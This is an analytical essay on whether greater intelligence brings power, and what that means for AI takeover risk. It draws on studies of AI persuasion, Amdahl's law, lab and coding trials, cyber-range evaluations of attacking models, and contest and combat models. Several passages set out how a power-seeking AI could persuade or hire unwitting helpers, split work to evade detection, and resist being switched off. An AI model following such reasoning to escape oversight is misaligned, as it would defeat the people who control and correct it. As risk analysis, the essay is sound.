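Warning people about AI persuasion reduces its effect in some cases. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI may have motives to persuade and may present evidence selectively. All participants then discussed a political question with an AI that tried to change their view. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half, and also telling people which side the AI would take had no noticeable further effect. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

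A warning had much less effect in a study of conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts* (2026), belief fell by 9.1 points even among people who knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The warning had no detectable effect, and very probably left at least half of the AI's influence intact. An AI that could not use evidence or reasoned counterargument was far less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand had suggested that warnings might work differently for factual beliefs. Political questions usually have respectable arguments on both sides, so a warned listener can discount one side's case, but a fact that contradicts a conspiracy theory is harder to dismiss.

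People in the 2026 debating experiments could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to people's sense that the persuader had made things up. It would be reassuring if warnings mainly made people resist bad arguments, but this result gives reason to doubt that they do.

No one in those experiments argued the other side, either. In an election or a courtroom, a rival would answer the claims, perhaps with an equally good AI, and the two effects might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that build the systems, since they can decide which positions their models argue for.

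### Reaching millions and controlling one

An AI can gain influence by persuading better in each conversation or by holding more conversations. Suppose 1,000 canvassers each talk to 20 people a day and shift opinion by 7 points, while an AI talks to a million people a day and shifts it by 13. The AI's total effect is about 93 times as large. A factor of 50 comes from holding more conversations, and a factor of less than two comes from persuading better in each one.

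The difficulty is getting people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes discussing housing policy with a stranger. If only one in fifty of the million agreed to talk, the AI would hold 20,000 conversations, as many as the canvassers. Websites and messaging services can also block accounts that fail an identity check.

Neither kind of advantage amounts to control over a chosen person. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. That is a large difference, but most opponents still did not support the policy, even though they had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Knowing more about the individual helped surprisingly little. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models people's earlier opinions, and in some versions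 their age, sex and politics, added less than half a point on average. A system might learn much more from years of private messages, and an AI that someone had come to trust as a friend might have more influence than any stranger, but these experiments tested neither possibility.

The case for precise control is therefore weak, even without considering how hard it is to simulate a chaotic brain. But an AI seeking help may not need it from a specific person. If it had a 2% chance of persuading any given employee to break a rule, it would probably fail with the one person who holds a particular key. It would very probably persuade at least one of 200 employees, though, if they decided independently and nobody reported the attempt first.

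## What does power require besides intelligence?

A system that persuades a technician to run an experiment still has to wait for the result. Kevin Kelly thinks that people who expect superhuman AI to transform the world overnight forget this. He calls their mistake "thinkism", the belief that a mind can solve any problem by thinking about it hard enough. *Thinkism*, the 2008 post on his blog The Technium that introduced the word, discusses a scenario popular with people who expect a sudden leap in technology. In it, a new AI works out within hours how artificial proteins fold and emails orders to laboratories that make such proteins. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which then builds more advanced ones. Kelly himself expects "not much" to happen the day after such an AI appears.

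His main examples are cancer and ageing. Nobody has enough data to know how cells age, and no amount of thinking about the existing papers will provide it. Someone has to do the experiments, which take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

Kelly (2017) argues that simulation does not eliminate the wait, because a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. People then have to check it against the real thing, which still takes time.

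But the details a simulation leaves out may not matter. Astronomers can calculate centuries of eclipses in moments, because the Moon's geology hardly affects its orbit. Cells are much harder to simplify. DeepMind's program AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of many proteins very well, so part of the protein scenario that Kelly found far-fetched has come true. But AlphaFold learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

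By 2017 Kelly was certain that AI would speed up discovery significantly, partly by generating questions that no human would ask. He objects only to the idea that it would produce instant results, and a system could become extremely dangerous without them.

### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats the problem as a matter of degree in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes that we ask in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much it helps with a given task to be cleverer, and how soon. Once intelligence is plentiful, something else will be scarce. He suggests five limits:

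- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and machines take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- People. Laws, habits and governments can hold back a technology that works, as they have with nuclear power.
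- Physical laws. No intelligence could send a message faster than light.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. An AI that has to wait for experiments on animals might invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. He guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. But he is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years' worth in a single year, because some experiments have to happen in sequence and not all will work the first time.

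He expects such large gains because a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill is scarce. Some discoveries also came long after they were possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of bacteria's immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. This is good evidence against the strongest form of Kelly's view, because what biologists lacked was an idea. But such ideas look easier in hindsight than they were, and successful researchers may keep succeeding partly because success brings them money and equipment.

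Other readers think Amodei concedes too much. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Nobody could be, but Amodei's estimate assumes only that some delays will remain.

### How much does faster thinking save?

Suppose that a fraction p of the time a project takes is thinking, and that an AI does this part s times as fast. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

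1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. It gives the following results:

| Share of the time that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If thinking takes up 80% of the time a task requires, even infinitely fast thinking speeds up the task only fivefold. Thinking ten times faster already gives a speed-up of about 3.6 times, so all further increases combined add less than the first tenfold increase did. If thinking takes up half the time, the limit is twofold. These diminishing returns don't depend on any assumption about chaos or the limits of the mind.

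Amodei forecasts a tenfold speed-up in biology. If thinking became instant and the rest of the work took as long as before, thinking would have to take up at least 90% of the time now, which is implausible for laboratory work. But better thinking can also shorten the rest. If thinking takes up 80% of the time, making it instant speeds up the work at most fivefold, but an AI that chose its experiments well enough to need half as many would raise that limit to tenfold. Running experiments side by side saves time too. Amodei remarks that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting their benefit takes a very large trial. A drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients.

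How much data a task needs also depends on the learner. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society will limit how fast AI can learn from experiments on people, such as drug trials or tests of economic policy. They cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so a better learner needs far less practice. This is a fair reply, although teenagers also have years of experience with moving objects and other people.

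### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether advice from AI can make up for a lack of laboratory skill. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

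Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The rest of the data suggest a small benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. It also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

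Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, which suggests that the beginners lacked manual skill, but they also received poor advice. In one task the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and more intelligent models would presumably make fewer such mistakes. The participants also had to work alone, whereas someone with money could hire a trained biologist. The trial is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence about what a much more capable system could do with skilled helpers.

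### More code, few extra releases

Software should be a much easier case for AI, because nobody has to wait for cells to grow. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, with records of which AI tools each one used and when. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of "commits", the batches of changes that developers save to a project, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

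The number of finished products rose much less. MIT Sloan reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases, though LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) reports only 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the parts of the work that people still do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, no amount of AI could make up for a shortage of human effort. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but the total time people spent on apps did not increase.

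According to the formula, if AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and releases rise by 30%, coding behaves as if it were about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. These estimates are rough because they treat every commit and every release as equal, which they surely aren't, since a developer may put more into each release than before.

Demirer and colleagues also studied tools that assist people, not systems that act on their own. A company could let AI review and release the code it writes, with some loss of quality. The bottleneck may be even weaker for someone who writes software to do harm, because malicious software doesn't need satisfied customers or a popular app store.

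### Does power come from minds or from tools?

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader version of the argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. People gained that ability through knowledge, tools and technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human power comes from these rather than from intelligence.

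The argument correctly explains the difference in power between ancient and modern people. It does not show that intelligence contributes little to power, because it compares people who are about equally intelligent. Both groups still need intelligence to use their tools, and people needed it to invent those tools.

If power comes mostly from tools, a newcomer can also gain power by getting hold of them. An AI wouldn't have to repeat the history of metalworking to use a factory, and it can operate much modern equipment through a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend controlling access through the rule of "least privilege", under which each system gets only the resources its task requires. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. Institutions can be slow to change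 even when delay is expensive. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology.

The AI Futures Project expects the boldest users, above all AI companies, governments and armed forces, to set the pace of AI adoption, so it thinks the most cautious institutions are the wrong ones to watch. Hospitals have been slow to adopt official prediction tools, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. These figures are much better evidence of how fast people will ask AI for advice than of how fast they will give it authority, because doctors who consult ChatGPT still sign the prescriptions themselves.

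In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who imagine that AI will simply dissolve human institutions. They expect the outcome to depend on how imperfect technology interacts with imperfect social systems, and they think the consequences are impossible to predict. This unpredictability is a good reason to distrust any detailed story of a takeover, though it is not evidence that institutions would prevent one.

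### Money, hands and machinery

An AI system that lacks a resource can try to buy it. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all through an ordinary computer. The system might soon earn the money it needs, since one AI system made its developer a fortune on a prediction market, though he doubted that he could repeat it. With that money, the system could hire people, who might never learn that their employer was a machine. If pay was not enough, it could try persuasion or deceit.

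Each of these methods leaves traces. Banks ask for identification, suppliers keep records, and employees talk. If each helper has an independent 1% chance of reporting something suspicious, a plan with 10 helpers has a 90% chance of staying secret, but one with 100 helpers has a 37% chance. A system can reduce the risk by giving each person a harmless-looking part of the job. Dividing the work this way takes more planning, which intelligence could supply, but it also makes mistakes harder to notice and correct.

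Harmful aims also change which limits apply. Amodei expects people to slow progress down partly because he assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect laws and people's wishes. A criminal doesn't wait for permission, and someone who makes a poison doesn't need to prove that it is safe. But people who work in secret lose much of the help available to an honest laboratory, which can advertise for staff and ask other experts why its experiment failed.

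Amodei evidently doesn't think the limits make powerful AI safe. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on AI's risks, he repeats the definition of powerful AI and says this is the level that raises concerns for civilisation as a whole.

### A population of copies

AIs might be dangerous without superhuman intelligence if there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines AIs with roughly human skills that want to take power from humanity. He argues that if there were about as many of them as there are people, we would face a "civilization-level problem" even if none of them were a genius. An overview of his writing on his blog, Cold Takes, describes an AI's ability to copy itself quickly as crucial.

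Amodei expects the computers that train a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so one copy that never stopped would do the work of about four employees even at human speed. A million copies would therefore do as much thinking as 44 million to 440 million full-time workers. That is well short of the world's workforce of billions, but three million copies at the highest speed would do the work of more than a billion people.

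These workers have no hands, however, and the formula for a partial speed-up applies to them too. A million copies can read a million papers at once, but they can't make a cell culture grow faster. They might also share the same blind spots, as every copy of KataGo did, so their attempts would not be fully independent. And they need computers, which other people own and can disconnect.

If Karnofsky is right, the overall danger is greater but depends less on superhuman intelligence. If AI systems with human-level intelligence could defeat humanity through numbers and speed, showing that further intelligence brings diminishing returns would give little reassurance. But the danger would come mainly from how easily AI systems can be copied, and greater intelligence might add only a little to it.

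### Three small armies

The larger side doesn't always win. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cites three conquests of the early 16th century as precedents for an AI takeover, because in each a small force defeated a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took the port of Goa in 1510 and the port of Malacca in 1511, each with a force of at most about 2,000.

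Disease accounts for much of the Spanish success in the Americas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the emperor. An epidemic may also have killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Afonso is a better precedent in this respect, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But he seized ports and trade routes rather than a large inland empire.

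The invaders also had local allies. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs fought beside Cortés, so the army that took the capital was mostly indigenous. Some of the peoples the Incas had conquered sided with Pizarro, and Afonso had local help at Goa. An AI might similarly gain power by helping one human group against another. Its allies would have their own reasons to help, so it might not have to persuade anyone to act against their interests.

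The conquerors were no more intelligent than the people they defeated. They had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés's success. The precedents therefore show that a small force can take over a society without being more intelligent, but they don't show that intelligence is enough. Kokotajlo's side can reply that a superhuman mind would be good at creating advantages like these, which may be true, but it would still have to build or steal them.

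These three successes were also picked from a longer record that includes failures. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived to reach Mexico. Without a count of all such expeditions, nobody can use the precedents to estimate how likely success is.

### Which bottlenecks would stop a system?

No plan can break physical laws, but few plans for doing harm need to. Missing information stops a system only if nothing in the world still contains that information. Otherwise, the system just has to search for it. People regularly overcome shortages of money, skilled workers or equipment, so a system at least as capable as they are could probably overcome them too.

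An AI faces a more serious barrier when people control something essential and knowingly refuse to provide it. It needs chips and electricity, and until it can maintain its own supply, it depends on people who could switch it off. To do so, they would have to recognise the danger, agree to act and find every copy. If businesses and hospitals had come to rely on the system, or a government was protecting it, switching it off might be technically easy but politically very hard.

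The remaining bottlenecks mostly cause delay, which can still defeat a plan if somebody is looking for it. If nobody is looking, delay doesn't make discovery more likely. Suppose a secret plan would take people 25 months, and each month carries a 5% chance of discovery. The plan then has a 28% chance of finishing unnoticed. If thinking takes up half the time, an AI that thinks instantly would finish in 12.5 months and raise that chance to 53%. If thinking takes up 80% of the time, the AI would finish in five months and raise the chance to 77%.

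## When does a small advantage produce a large danger?

Even where extra intelligence still improves a skill, the improvement may be worth very little. DragonGod, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued this using the example of an insurer that offers $1 million of cover against an accident, for which customers will pay at most $100,000. If each customer has a 90% chance of avoiding the accident, the average payout is $100,000 and the insurer breaks even. If it can pick out customers with a 99% chance, it makes $90,000 on each, on average. Improving to 99.9% adds another $9,000, and improving to 99.99% adds $900.

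Each improvement cuts the error rate to a tenth, so DragonGod counts the improvements as equal gains in accuracy, but each is worth only a tenth as much as the one before. DragonGod offers this as an illustration rather than a proof, and expects returns to diminish sharply for many other mental abilities too.

The arithmetic is right, but each insurance policy depends on a single prediction, while many plans work only if a long series of things all go well.

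### Plans with many steps

If a plan has n independent steps, and each succeeds with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability p^n. The table gives the results for plans of three lengths:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

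Suppose the 100-step plan is worth $1 million to whoever completes it. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% adds about $366,000 to the plan's expected value, and raising it to 99.9% adds another $539,000. Going to 99.99% adds only $85,000, and each improvement after that is worth about a tenth of the one before, as in DragonGod's example. The returns on a long plan therefore rise steeply before they flatten, while those on an insurance policy, which is in effect a one-step plan, diminish from the start.

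Such a plan is a link with very high elasticity in the chain from thinking to harm. The elasticity of p^n with respect to p is n, so raising p by 1% multiplies the chance of completing 100 steps by about 2.7. One such link could outweigh several with diminishing returns, although the gains eventually stop because p can't exceed 100%.

The steep part comes when the error rate is around one in n. A system that has mastered 100-step plans can improve little on them, but it is only beginning to manage 1,000-step plans. Further skill therefore adds much danger only if longer plans can do more harm than shorter ones. The calculation assumes that the planner can't repair a failed step, but feedback often makes repair possible.

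### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a test of roughly this kind. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

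If the steps were independent and equally hard, these results would imply a success rate per step of about 96.3% in April and 98.4% in May. An improvement of two percentage points per step would have doubled the number of completed attacks.

With only ten attempts, however, two equally good models would differ by at least this much 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The steps also probably varied in difficulty. If they had been equally hard, the April version would have completed about 18 on average, but it completed 22. It may have got through most of the attack easily and then got stuck on a few difficult steps, and the newer version may just be much better at those.

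The test was also easier than a real attack. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI has since built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

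The models differed much less on individual tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports success rates on single network attacks of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a plan needed 50 such attacks in a row, a model with a 94% success rate would complete the plan in about one attempt in 20, while a model that never failed would always complete it. But compounding may not fully explain the gap. AISI saw the successful models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier simulations. A single obstacle that only the newer models could overcome would produce the same all-or-nothing results.

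The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the impressive cyber results of recent models reflect long-term trends rather than a sudden jump in capability. Steady progress on single tasks can still produce a sudden jump in completed attacks.

Zero Energy still wasn't a full test against defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the attack. A router fault also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

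### Contests that a small edge decides

Against an opponent, success depends on being better than the other side rather than on reaching a fixed standard. Economists often model this with a "contest success function". If one side has strength x and the other has strength y, the first wins with probability

x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m measures how reliably the stronger side wins. When m is 1, a side that is 10% stronger wins 52% of the time, as if it held 110 tickets in a raffle and its rival held 100. It wins 72% of the time when m is 10, and 99% of the time when m is 50.

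In the extreme case, the stronger side always wins. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an invasion in which the attacker's weapons damage the territory it hopes to take. Both sides commit military effort, and whichever commits more wins. In such a contest, a slight lead is enough to win, so a larger one brings no further benefit.

The exponent is meaningless without a specified measure of strength. If we used the square of that measure instead, the same contest would have half the exponent. Unlike a 10% lead in money or soldiers, a 10% lead in intelligence isn't a definite quantity.

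A small advantage is more likely to decide a contest that has many separate rounds. A side that wins 52.4% of rounds will win a best-of-1,001 match about 93% of the time. High-speed share trading is like this, since a firm can make thousands of small trades in a day. A forecaster with the modest edge over the market that Alexander estimates could lose one large bet, but would very probably make money overall on thousands of small ones. A small advantage can also decide a race, because the first to find a software flaw may get all the benefit.

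A coup is closer to a raffle because it happens once and the loyalty of a single regiment may settle it. Most political struggles probably fall somewhere in between, but nobody has measured the exponent for a conflict between people and an AI.

A high exponent m favors whichever side is stronger, so it can protect people as well as endanger them. Suppose an AI is half as strong as everyone opposing it. If m is 1, the AI wins a third of the time, but if m is 10, it wins about once in a thousand. With a high exponent, the danger is small while people hold a clear lead and becomes large soon after they lose it.

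### Numbers against quality

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a model of battle during the First World War in which numbers outweigh quality. Army A has A soldiers, each of whom puts a enemies out of action per hour, and army B has B soldiers, each of whom puts b out of action. The armies therefore shrink at the rates

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so the army with the larger value of soldier quality times the square of its numbers wins. An army outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to match its opponent, and one outnumbered ten to one needs them to be a hundred times as effective.

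Small advantages have large effects in this model too. If 1,100 soldiers fight 1,000 equally good ones to the finish, the larger army wins with 458 survivors. If each army has 1,000 soldiers but one army's are 10% more effective, that army wins with only 302 survivors.

If intelligence improved only the quality of each fighter, Lanchester's law would favour humanity because of its much larger numbers. But an AI might copy itself, limited by the computers or machines it could find to run on. It could also use strategy to divide its opponents. An army of 800 would lose to 1,000 equally good soldiers fighting together, but it would beat two groups of 500, one after the other, with 374 survivors. Cortés and Pizarro similarly exploited divisions among their enemies.

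The square law assumes that every soldier can shoot at any enemy. In a narrow pass where soldiers can fight only one against one, an army's strength is the quality of its soldiers multiplied by their number, so a side outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers only ten times as effective to match its enemy. Many conflicts involving AI would fit neither rule. For example, if copies of a program share a blind spot, extra copies may add nothing.

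### Thresholds in harm

Sometimes skill grows steadily but the harm it allows jumps. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. He imagines what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. A slight improvement that let a system find such a technology could take it from adding nothing to this danger to adding a great deal.

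A threshold can also magnify what an AI adds to its users' abilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that making a certain weapon takes skill four standard deviations above average, which about one person in 32,000 has. If an AI adviser raised everyone's skill by one standard deviation, about one in 740 could make it, 43 times as many people. A second improvement of the same size would multiply the number by 17, and a third by 7. This example assumes that skill is the only obstacle. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the chatbots of 2025 had at most a modest effect on what beginners could do.

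We don't know where such thresholds are, or whether they exist. If we thought a threshold was equally likely to be anywhere in some range of capability, each equal step through that range would add the same amount to the expected harm. Expected danger can therefore rise smoothly even when the actual danger would jump at the threshold.

Diminishing returns to intelligence may make thresholds harder to guard against, because a government that answers a dangerous model with a better one of its own gains less from being ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that near a performance ceiling the better model has little or no advantage left, so safety depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. The paper gives the example of a program that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very good one might not easily find a cure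 for a poison designed with a slightly weaker program.

### When attackers and defenders both improve

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses contest functions to model what happens in ground invasions and attacks through undiscovered software flaws as both sides invest more. In each case, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

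An example shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately, each with the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds any flaw the defender missed.

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
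| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

At first, getting better at finding flaws mostly helps the attacker, because the defender still misses nearly everything the attacker finds. Later, the defender finds almost all the flaws, so few are left to exploit. The same improvement in AI could therefore raise the danger at one stage and lower it at another.

The later stage arrives only if the program has a limited number of flaws and someone repairs them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the point about repairs in relation to organisations that are slow to adopt new technology. If the attacker invests and the defender doesn't, the attacker gains, even if equal investment would have favoured the defender. New software also brings new flaws, which could keep both sides at the stage shown in the middle of the table.

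The pattern may not hold for other weapons. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe's results vary widely between military scenarios, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. In biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attack already has the advantage and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence, but biology clearly differs from software because nobody can send a fix to every human body overnight.

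More power for the attacker doesn't always mean more harm either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They fare best when defence is much easier than attack. They fare worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack has a great advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less damaging. This result depends on shorter wars doing less damage, which would not be true of a weapon that could kill millions in a day.

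### Where danger grows more slowly than skill

The risk of detection compounds over the steps of an attack, as skill does. If every step carries a 2% chance that somebody notices and stops the attack, even a perfect attacker will complete 32 steps only 52% of the time, and 100 steps only 13% of the time. Unavoidable bad luck limits success in the same way. Greater skill at each step can't raise these limits, though the attacker could get round them by using fewer steps or hiding better. Irregular found no real improvement in hiding: GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on its evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although the newer model was better at attacking. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

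Defenders can also use several barriers in succession. If each of three independent barriers stops nine attacks in ten, one attack in a thousand gets through. If the attacker then makes ten times as many attempts, the defender can cancel the gain by adding a fourth such barrier. This defence works very well against large numbers of attacks, but much less well against cleverer ones. If a more intelligent attacker could pass each barrier half the time instead of one time in ten, it would get through all three 125 times as often. Barriers that share a weakness also protect no better than a single barrier against an attack that exploits it.

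How much an attacker's skill matters depends on what happens when it fails. If it can try ten times without penalty, an attacker that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, so doubling its success rate hardly adds to the danger. If the first failure ends the campaign, the same improvement doubles its chances, from 30% to 60%. Severe consequences for failure therefore reduce the danger at every level of skill, but they also make the remaining danger more sensitive to further gains in skill.

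In a contest where only relative strength matters, equal proportional improvements on both sides cancel out. If x and y both double, the formula gives the same chance of winning. It is uncertain whether defenders will keep up in practice. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that AI may help attackers more than defenders, because new problems such as the growing cost of running the most capable models could add to attackers' existing advantage. But the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy cost only $168. A company could presumably pay a similar amount to attack its own network first and close whatever route the model found.

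Companies would have to do this before criminals had equally good models. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects models that anyone can download to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, because such models have been four to six months behind the best. He advises organisations to fix known flaws within hours rather than days.
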